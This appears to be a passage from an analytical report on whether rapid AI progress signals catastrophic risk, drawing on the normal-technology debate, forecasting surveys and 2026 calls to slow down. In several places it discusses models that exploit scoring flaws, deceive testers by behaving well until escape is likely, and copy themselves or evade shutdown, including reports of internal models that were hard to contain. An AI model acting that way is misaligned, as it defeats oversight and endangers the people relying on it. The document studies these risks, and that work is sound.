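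The pace is weak evidence that developers are in a reckless race. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they are. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if they are and 4% if they aren't, or 7% overall. She also thinks progress this fast had an 80% chance of happening in a reckless race and a 40% chance otherwise. Seeing this progress should raise her probability of a reckless race to two-thirds and her estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 8%.

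Someone who already knows how the companies behave should change her estimate even less. If she can see how long they test each model, what they spend on security and whether they delay releases when tests go badly, she learns almost nothing more about their caution from the pace of progress. Slower progress wouldn't necessarily make them careful, either. If a chip shortage halved the pace, the companies would still be rivals, and the one that fell behind might be even more tempted to cut its testing.

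## Arguments that the pace is weak evidence of catastrophe

People who doubt that fast progress points to catastrophe mostly accept the measurements of the pace. Some expect slow adoption to limit the harm. Others think that a system's aims matter far more than how fast it was developed, or that the pace won't last.

### From a new method to its use

The best-known version of the argument about use is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to bring great change, but over decades.

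Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, and innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads and organisations adapt. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example from software. Large language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, and people making simple apps for themselves are early adopters. Measures such as METR's time horizons track only the methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and harms arise mostly from use, so doubling capability need not double either.

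Each later stage has its own speed limit, such as safety in medicine. Epic's program for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. The productivity benefits of electricity took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Learning from the real world also takes time. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to make each round of driving safe before they could attempt a larger one.

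Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that power must increase with them. A firm can limit an agent's power by giving it access only to the files it needs, monitoring what it does, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-outs. They expect market forces to encourage such controls, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their example is Cruise, a self-driving car company that expanded more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

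In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that news about capabilities should hardly change anyone's mind about their view that AI is a normal technology. They write that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to agree with them and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree. In terms of Bayes' rule, they treat such news as having a likelihood ratio close to 1.

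They do make one prediction that capability tests can check, which is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events. The Metaculus tournament results are only just consistent with this. A clear lead for the bots on questions about wars and elections would count against it.

### The AI Futures Project's rebuttal

The AI Futures Project replied later in 2025 that Narayanan and Kapoor were studying the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine the pace of adoption. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis program while its doctors consult ChatGPT without seeking approval. The two sides also disagree about how common this is. The rebuttal cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites a survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion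 on a diagnosis.

The behaviour of doctors matters less for catastrophic risk than that of AI companies, governments and armed forces, the adopters the AI Futures Project considers most important. A company can use its own model for AI research without persuading a hospital or rebuilding a factory, and few regulations restrict this. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis. The AI Futures Project considers it central to any arms race, because armed forces buy AI from the same companies as everyone else. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four of these companies.

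Misuse further weakens the argument from slow adoption, because a single attacker can use AI to carry out a cyberattack, while AI can change medicine only if thousands of hospitals adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, without a single moment at which AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden break, but argues that exponential growth is gradual too and can still be fast enough to be dangerous.

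The two sides disagree more deeply about control. The AI Futures Project thinks that monitoring and restricted access will work while AI is close to human level, and could provide valuable time. But it thinks they would be about as useful against a far more capable AI as a good password is against a national intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their employees are working for the enemy, which is roughly the alignment problem. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) also argues that people cannot keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs, though it accepts that AI may spread slowly.

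Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before further measurements resolved the question. They say nuclear war is different because more observation wouldn't remove most of the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project answers that the line between the two kinds of risk is blurred and that uncertainty is no reason to act as if a danger were absent. In early March 2020, some people dismissed forecasts of a coronavirus pandemic because the forecasts depended on unproven assumptions about the virus's spread outside China.

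The asteroid comparison supports the AI Futures Project's view that the risk should be taken seriously, since astronomers were right to track YR4 before they knew it would miss. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the narrower question of evidence, because settling whether advanced AI develops dangerous aims requires studying its aims, which rising benchmark scores don't measure.

### The same camp in November 2026

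Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations about capabilities have since moved closer to their critics'. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that they expect AI to keep improving quickly. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, even if AI designs drugs much faster, clinical trials will still take years. They treat this delay as the starting point for analysis, and want to know how far simulation and better regulation could shorten the trials.

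They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to this, though they conceded in a footnote to the guide that if it happened, they were more likely to be wrong about everything. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to test regularly whether agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by frontier agents. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, which fits Epoch AI's difficulty in getting good research out of the same generation of models.

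METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't contradict them, because it concerns well-specified tasks. But their argument now depends much more than it did in 2025 on the gap between such tasks and open-ended research. If agents learned to do open-ended research, an AI company could use them immediately, and slow adoption elsewhere would not hold back the research feedback loop.

They also want societies to rely on many defences, and they call resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected. Hardening infrastructure and reforming institutions take years, so someone who accepts this programme still has a reason to care how fast capabilities advance, because faster progress leaves less time for that work.

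### What a system aims at

How quickly developers reach a level of capability doesn't by itself determine what the resulting system will try to do. If two companies trained identical models on the same data with the same methods, one after two years of research and the other after twenty, the models would have the same aims. The agent that went to the coin's old location after the coin was moved would have learned the wrong goal at any pace of research.

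Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the most pessimistic writers on AI, rest their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) mainly on the difficulty of alignment rather than the pace of progress. They argue that training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same well-behaved answers, so developers can't choose which aims a model ends up with. Asterisk's review of the book, *More Was Possible*, summarises the next step in the argument, which is that whatever a superintelligence wants, keeping humans alive won't be the most efficient way to get it. On this view, extinction is the default result of building a superintelligence, and the only hope is not to try to build one.

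Nothing in that argument depends on a date, so slow progress wouldn't reassure Yudkowsky and Soares unless people used the time to stop or to find a much better method. The recent pace didn't create their pessimism either. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a post that Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In the post, ostensibly a joke, he called it obvious that humanity wouldn't solve alignment "or even try very hard".

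One reply is that the speed of progress and the aims of the models may have a common cause. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress since late 2024, and it rewards a model for passing a check, whether or not the model did what the developer wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe one form of it, training towards a single goal over a long period, as notorious for going wrong. They mention an agent in a boat-racing game that circled forever, hitting the same targets, because this scored more points than finishing the race. But they expected agents trained this way to be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

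That expectation looks less safe now that METR has to check whether models exploited flaws in the scoring on very hard tasks. The pace is therefore some evidence about models' aims, because it suggests that developers have come to rely on a training method with a known weakness. But it is weak evidence, because anyone can examine the training methods and the cheating directly. Someone who already knows about both learns almost nothing more about a model's aims from how soon it arrived.

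### Gradual progress and sudden thresholds

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humanity gets only one real attempt at alignment, because methods that work on weak systems may fail on the first system able to take over. The philosopher Will MacAskill disputed this in a 2025 review of their book. He argued that large, sudden leaps in capability now look unlikely, so people will be able to study systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, learn what goes wrong and use them to help with the next ones. He accepted that progress could be very fast, with only months or years between automated AI research and superintelligence.

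Smooth growth in a skill can suddenly change what a model can achieve with it. Suppose an attack has ten steps, a model has the same independent chance of getting each step right, and any mistake ends the attempt. Suppose also that the model's odds of success on each step double every 3.6 months, as METR finds time horizons do.

| Months | Odds on each step | Success on each step | Success on all ten |
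|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3.6 | 2 | 67% | 1.7% |
| 7.2 | 4 | 80% | 11% |
| 10.8 | 8 | 89% | 31% |
| 14.4 | 16 | 94% | 55% |
| 18 | 32 | 97% | 74% |

Although the skill improves at a constant rate, the attack goes from almost always failing to usually working in under 11 months, between the second and fifth rows. If the odds doubled every seven months, the same change would take 21 months. Progress can therefore be equally smooth at both speeds, but the faster one leaves people about half as much time to react.

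AISI's results on its 32-step attack showed a somewhat similar pattern. Within a few months, models went from never completing the attack to succeeding in most attempts. Real agents can fix some of their mistakes, so their success rates may not follow the table.

MacAskill's argument partly holds. An evaluator who measured each step would see 50%, 67% and 80%, and could predict the rest of the table. Gradual progress gives much more warning to people who test the components of a dangerous task than to those who wait for the whole task to succeed.

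Failed attempts can also serve as warnings for some dangers. If an attacker can keep trying with little effort and no consequences, even a 1.7% success rate is dangerous, because a hundred attempts would have more than an 80% chance of producing at least one success. An AI system that tried to escape human control and failed would probably alert people, who could then respond. But a system able to judge its own chances might behave well until it was likely to succeed, leaving people no failures to learn from.

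Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception of this kind as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, which investigators can't do with a human suspect, and better AI also helps developers detect deception. Their answer is reasonable as long as the tests work, but evidence that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested weakens it.

### The computing overhang

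Some people argue that early progress makes a catastrophe less likely. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that many at the company thought it would be safest for artificial general intelligence to arrive soon and then improve slowly. One reason was that an early arrival would leave less of a "compute overhang". The world's stock of chips keeps growing, so if developers held back for years and then resumed, they could use all the accumulated computing power at once, and capability might jump.

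Training computation for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If developers halted larger training runs for two years and then caught up in one step, the next model would use 25 times as much computation as the last, and nobody would have studied a model that used five times as much. But the new model would use no more computation than the one they would have trained by then without the halt, and people would have had two years to prepare before any larger model existed. Whether the halt left them worse off would depend on whether they learn more from studying intermediate models or from having that time.

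Another weakness of the argument is that the stock of chips depends on demand. Companies buy chips because they expect to profit from better models, so a long halt would probably reduce demand and leave less of an overhang. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, and critics pointed out that someone worried about a glut of computing power would not normally try to enlarge it. Governments could also deal with an overhang by requiring developers to scale up in stages after a halt.

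Developers have since used up some of the slack, because training computation has grown faster than the supply of chips. Some remains, since a company that spends most of its research computation on experiments could still put several times as much into a final training run.

Altman's preferred combination also required slow improvement after the first very capable systems arrived. The spending that made progress fast makes slow improvement harder to achieve, because a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of an automated researcher as soon as it has one. The argument is a good reason to be wary of badly planned pauses, but it is little reassurance about a pace that comes largely from building up the same stock of chips that would make such pauses dangerous.

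### Growth curves that bend

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to extrapolating rapid growth at all. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than any human. For that to happen, growth would have to keep accelerating for a long time. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered.

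Several of his reasons concern diminishing returns. Good ideas get harder to find. Chipmakers kept doubling chip density for decades, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling had come to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Any process also has some part that is hard to speed up, which eventually holds back the rest. Physical limits on energy and materials also apply.

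Thorstad adds that growth in computing power isn't the same as growth in intelligence. In computer chess and weather forecasting, exponentially more computation has brought roughly linear improvements in performance. Someone who uses computing power as a measure of intelligence will therefore predict an explosion that the results don't show.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's intellectual work grows more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Their estimate counts yearly improvements in chips and software toward AI's growth, but measures human effort mainly by the number of researchers, even though human researchers get better chips and software too.

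These are good reasons to doubt that any trend will continue for long. They are less decisive about the research feedback loop, because the exponent r in the simple model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and the central estimates of r that Chan and colleagues cite are above 1. Linear gains can also be decisive when the aim is to beat an opponent. A chess player rated 400 points above another can expect to score about 91% against them, even if the stronger player's rating rose linearly.

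A catastrophe may not require anything like a singularity, because AI capabilities can still reach a dangerous level as their growth slows. For example, time horizons might start at 27 hours and take 3.6 months to double, with each later doubling taking one and a half times as long as the one before.

| Time horizon | If doublings stay at 3.6 months | If each takes 1.5 times as long |
|---|---|---|
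| A working month (167 hours) | 9 months | 14 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 7 years |

A severe slowdown would postpone the first level by only a few months and the second by about five years. Time horizons on tidy software tasks don't measure danger, but a slowdown in any growing ability would likewise delay distant levels more than near ones. Thorstad's objections are strong reasons to doubt forecasts of systems vastly beyond human ability, but they give much less reason to discount the risk from a model slightly better than today's at hacking or virology.

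### Faster defence and safety research

Narayanan and Kapoor think that giving defenders powerful AI often favours them over attackers, because they can search their own systems for flaws first. Google, for example, has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed programs unusual inputs to see what breaks.

They also doubt that developers could prevent misuse by restricting the models. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. Protection therefore must come mainly from mail filters, browsers and trained staff, all of which AI can improve. If developers made their models useless for finding software flaws, determined attackers could train their own, and defenders would have nothing comparable.

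Whether faster AI helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on how fast people can act on what it finds. Suppose both sides are looking for the same flaw. Let λ be the defender's chance of finding it per month, μ the attacker's, and d the number of months it takes to install a repair. If the chances stay constant over time, the probability that the defender installs the repair before the attacker finds the flaw is:

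λ / (λ + μ) · e^(−μd)

The fraction is the chance that the defender finds the flaw first, and the second term is the chance that the attacker doesn't find it while the repair is being installed. If each side takes ten months on average to find the flaw and the repair takes one month to install, the defender succeeds 45% of the time. If AI makes both searches ten times as fast but installation still takes a month, the defender's success rate falls to 18%. If installation also becomes ten times as fast, the rate returns to 45%.

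Even when AI improves attack and defence equally, attackers gain if hospitals and firms install repairs no faster than before. Defenders' disadvantage may be temporary, because a flaw stays repaired and proofs like those Claude wrote for 123 software libraries can rule out whole classes of flaws. But a fast pace could make the meantime more dangerous, especially for organisations that update their systems slowly.

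If AI speeds up alignment research and capability research by the same factor, researchers will have done as much alignment work by the time a given capability arrives as they would have at a slower pace. If it speeds up capability research sevenfold but alignment research, which is harder to check, only threefold, they will have done about 43% as much.

Companies could make up the difference by giving alignment a larger share of their AI labour. At those speeds, a company that devotes 3% of its research effort to safety would have to raise that to about 7%. This would be a small increase by the industry's standards, so a fast pace doesn't force safety research to fall behind. That would happen because companies chose not to shift the effort, or because the work needed something that AI labour can't supply.

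The AI Futures Project warns that AI systems used for defence or safety research may be useless or harmful if they are themselves misaligned, a problem that extra labour wouldn't solve. In the worst ending of its scenario, China and the United States use misaligned systems to defend against each other, and the two systems make a deal. Before a company counts research by its AI systems as extra safety work, it needs evidence that it can trust them, and people must be able to judge that evidence without relying on the same systems.

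## Whether the pace has changed minds about the risk

If fast progress is strong evidence of danger, the people it surprised should have become more worried since 2022. The best test would be to ask the same people about the risk before and after the surprise. Most of the evidence is less direct, but it suggests that people have changed their timelines much more readily than their estimates of catastrophic risk.

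### Accuracy and worry in the 2022 tournament

The 169 participants in the 2022 tournament forecast both the next few years and the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked whether participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025 had given higher or lower estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

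The pace may still have changed people's minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. A superforecaster who had given AI a 2% chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal may have become much more worried when it did, but the data can't show that.

The result is also weak evidence about AI in particular, because the 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Suppose accuracy on four AI questions had a 0.5 correlation with worry about AI, and accuracy on the other 34 had none. If all the questions were independent and counted equally, the correlation between overall accuracy and worry would be only 0.5 × √(4/38), or about 0.16. With 169 participants, a correlation of about 0.15 or less could easily be due to chance, so the tournament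 could have missed a fairly strong link between accuracy on AI questions and worry about AI.

On the AI questions alone, the domain experts, who were the more worried group, did better. But this comparison covers only two groups, and specialists may expect larger effects of every kind from their own field.

Some of the worry seems to have little to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. Few changed their minds during the tournament, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. One participant later blamed the format, saying he had never seen a long written comment thread change anyone's beliefs on such complicated subjects.

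Before the tournament, its organisers warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that feedback on forecasts of existential risk comes slowly and that good short-term proxies for their accuracy are hard to find. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, just after GPT-4's release, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating online and in video calls, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists, and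 the search for them started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

Everyone in both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

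Members of both groups listed the speed of recent progress among the best arguments for concern, but nobody in the concerned group raised their estimate. Six lowered it, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. The reaction to GPT-4 seems to have made these participants more hopeful.

#### What would change their estimates

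The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible events that might settle part of the dispute by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what the estimate would have to be if it didn't happen, and ranked the events by how much a person could expect to learn from them:

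value of information = p · D(a, c) + (1 − p) · D(b, c)

Here p is the chance of the event and c is the person's current estimate of catastrophe. Her estimate would become a if the event happened and b if it didn't. D measures how far a new estimate x is from the current one:

D(x, c) = x · log(x/c) + (1 − x) · log((1 − x)/(1 − c))

An event scores low if it would hardly change a forecaster's estimate of the risk, or if it would change her estimate a lot but almost certainly won't happen. Suppose she puts the risk at 20% and gives some event a 35% chance. Suppose also that her estimate would rise to 28% if the event happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. She can then expect to learn about 2% as much from the event's outcome as she would from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. For the concerned group, 2% was one of the better scores.

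The table gives the median answers for six events.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes, if no | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves the Collatz conjecture, or an open Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.10% | Happened |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65%, 70% | 25%, 16% | 0.12%, 0.12% | Not yet reliable |
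| AI becomes 100 times as efficient within one month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 23% | 0.30%, 0.10% | No known case |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1.0%, 0.1% | No known finding of all three |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | 17%, 3% | 32%, 22% | 0.25%, 0.10% | No known case |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12%, 5% | 10%, 26% | 0.05%, 0.11% | Spending has grown instead |

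The Riemann hypothesis is on both Hilbert's list and the Clay institute's, so the first event has happened, although a panel has to confirm it under the project's rules. Both groups had thought it unlikely and had predicted that it would change the risk by almost nothing. The concerned group's median risk estimate was slightly lower if AI solved such a problem than if it didn't, but these were ten-minute forecasts, so the direction may be noise.

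The answers on efficiency bear most directly on speed. Nearly everyone agreed that a 100-fold gain in efficiency in a month would be a bad sign, since it would suggest that AI was improving itself. That is far faster than anything seen since 2022, as Epoch AI's guess for the recent rate is about tenfold a year. A collapse in investment would have reassured both groups, but neither expected one, so its absence should raise the concerned group's estimate of the risk by only about a percentage point.

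Participants disagreed about whether very fast economic growth would be good or bad news. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how their estimates of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said they would raise their estimate, eight would lower it and four wouldn't change it. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would be evidence that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

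#### How little of the gap the events explain

The question about copying, resources and shutdown had the most potential to bring the groups together. In a typical pair, a sceptic and a concerned participant were 22.7 percentage points apart. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow this gap by about 5%, or roughly one point. Most of the narrowing would come from the concerned participant worrying less if years passed without such a finding.

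AISI's reports of agents taking unapproved action against real people are more relevant to this question than any mathematical proof, but they are far from showing that a model can copy itself, obtain resources and resist shutdown outside a test.

The two groups mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected delays from robotics, slow deployment and a long tail of tasks that still needed people.

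Speed could matter a great deal at that later stage. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. A sceptic who came to expect a few decades of delay instead of four centuries would have to move some of that 30% into this century. Faster progress on benchmarks is only weak evidence for a shorter delay, because it doesn't show that robots or institutions will move faster too.

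The numbers come from only 22 people, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed. They are also predictions of how people would react, and real reactions may differ. The concerned group gave the copying-and-shutdown event a 40% chance when they had ten minutes to make a forecast, and 25% when they had about an hour and a slightly reworded version.

Readers drew different lessons from the stalemate. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that a complicated argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. Another thought the concerned group had to rely on theory because they were predicting something without precedent. The most informative event for each group was a change of mind among people it already trusted, such as superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. Opinions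 might therefore stay the same for years and then shift together.

### Earlier dates, the same 5%

Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers cover far more people and span the months when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the questions have stayed almost identical from year to year, so readers can compare how expected dates and fears of a very bad outcome have changed.

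| Survey | Median date for AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier, but the estimated chance of disaster did not change. In 2023 Grace also asked three versions of a question specifically about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, but its *FAQ* says the results are still to come, so the comparison ends with 2023.

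Concerned researchers don't seem to have inflated the 5% median by being more likely to respond. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, but the invitation didn't mention risk, and the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines.

The pace may have changed some researchers' estimates even though the median stayed the same. Most versions of the question have no deadline, and people can expect a danger to arrive sooner without thinking it more likely to arrive eventually. Many people also answer in round numbers. If a researcher becomes 90% sure instead of 75% sure that human-level AI will arrive, and thinks its arrival would carry a 6.7% risk of disaster, her overall estimate should rise from 5% to 6%, but she would probably still write 5%. The survey could therefore have missed small increases, but the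 median would have risen if researchers had generally doubled their estimates.

#### How much the wording matters

The wording of a question can change researchers' forecasts far more than a year of progress does. In 2023 Grace randomly assigned researchers to forecast either when machines would be able to do every task or when they would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this 69-year gap as an example of how unreliable expert surveys can be.

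Estimates of extinction risk vary even more. In a survey of the public connected with the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of rare events. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who have more settled views or more practice with probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would be much larger than any change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

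Comparing different groups of people can also mislead. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event began, their mean estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023. Rapid progress between the two surveys may have contributed to the difference, but the audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk. The organisers had also reworded the question to ask about "unimpeded" AI advances and had respondents pick a range instead of writing in a number.

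The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel has followed timelines more closely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's April and May forecasts of when AI would beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those assuming this would happen before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Superforecasters have usually been much less worried than experts about extinction, so their slightly earlier date is another sign that views on timelines and on extinction risk can move separately.

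Critics objected to the wording of an earlier question, in which the panel compared slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Even the slowest option had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less progress could pick the slow scenario as the best match.

The institute did accept another objection, and it corrected its report in December 2025. It had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 but presented the answers as probabilities. Someone who gave a 51% chance to an unmistakably rapid outcome might not know whether to answer 51% or 100%. The error did not affect the dates from 2026.

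### Hinton, Bengio and the 2023 pause letter

Some people have changed their minds completely, which medians may not show. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He argued explicitly from the speed of progress, comparing the technology with that of five years earlier: "Take the difference and propagate it forwards. That's scary."

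Hinton also changed his mind because thousands of copies of a digital model can learn different things and share them immediately, which people can't do. He concluded that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence. That argument would hold even if developers had taken decades longer to build GPT-4, though GPT-4's performance helped convince him.

Yoshua Bengio had known the main arguments about dangerous AI for years, but he came to think they would matter sooner. He told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had once expected human-level AI in decades or centuries, and now thought it could come within a few years or decades. He worried most that it could arrive within five years, because scientists and governments would probably need longer than that to prepare.

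Others saw the same models and reached very different conclusions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and almost certainly knows about the progress. Its survey found that many AI experts had had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas, which may explain part of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor came to expect rapid improvement but did not change their minds about the main danger.

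In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023, signatories including Bengio and Elon Musk asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Citing both speed and capability, they objected to an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control, and wrote that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. They gave no example of a model that had escaped control. No leading laboratory announced a pause, but the public debate that followed helped reassure some participants in the institute's project that spring.

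### Calls to slow down in 2026

The newer appeals focus on a future speed-up. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AI doing AI research could move too fast for people to supervise, even if progress so far had been harmless.

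Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Those measures address what models can do and how they behave, and would make sense at any pace. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he also proposed a rule to limit speed directly, which would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

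METR's study of Anthropic took 77 days, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would give outside evaluators just about enough time for one serious investigation. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 1.8 over that period. The rule would therefore slow each step without stopping progress, and its value would depend on whether anyone could act on what the evaluators found.

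David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that a leading company would be shaping the rules for its own benefit. His objection is a reason to examine who would bear the costs, since a large company can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than a small rival, but it doesn't address whether automated research is dangerous. The waiting rule would also restrict Anthropic's strongest models, so the company has commercial reasons both to support and to oppose the plan.

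The clearest claims about misbehaviour come from inside the laboratories. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026), Axios reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

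The stated reason here was the models' behaviour combined with their capabilities. Speed matters mainly because it leaves staff less time to find a fix before the next model arrives. Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the failures were, because Axios reported employees' accounts of private tests. If the companies published those tests and the results showed models copying themselves or resisting shutdown outside a controlled setting, that would be the kind of evidence that sceptics said in 2023 would raise their estimates of the risk tenfold.
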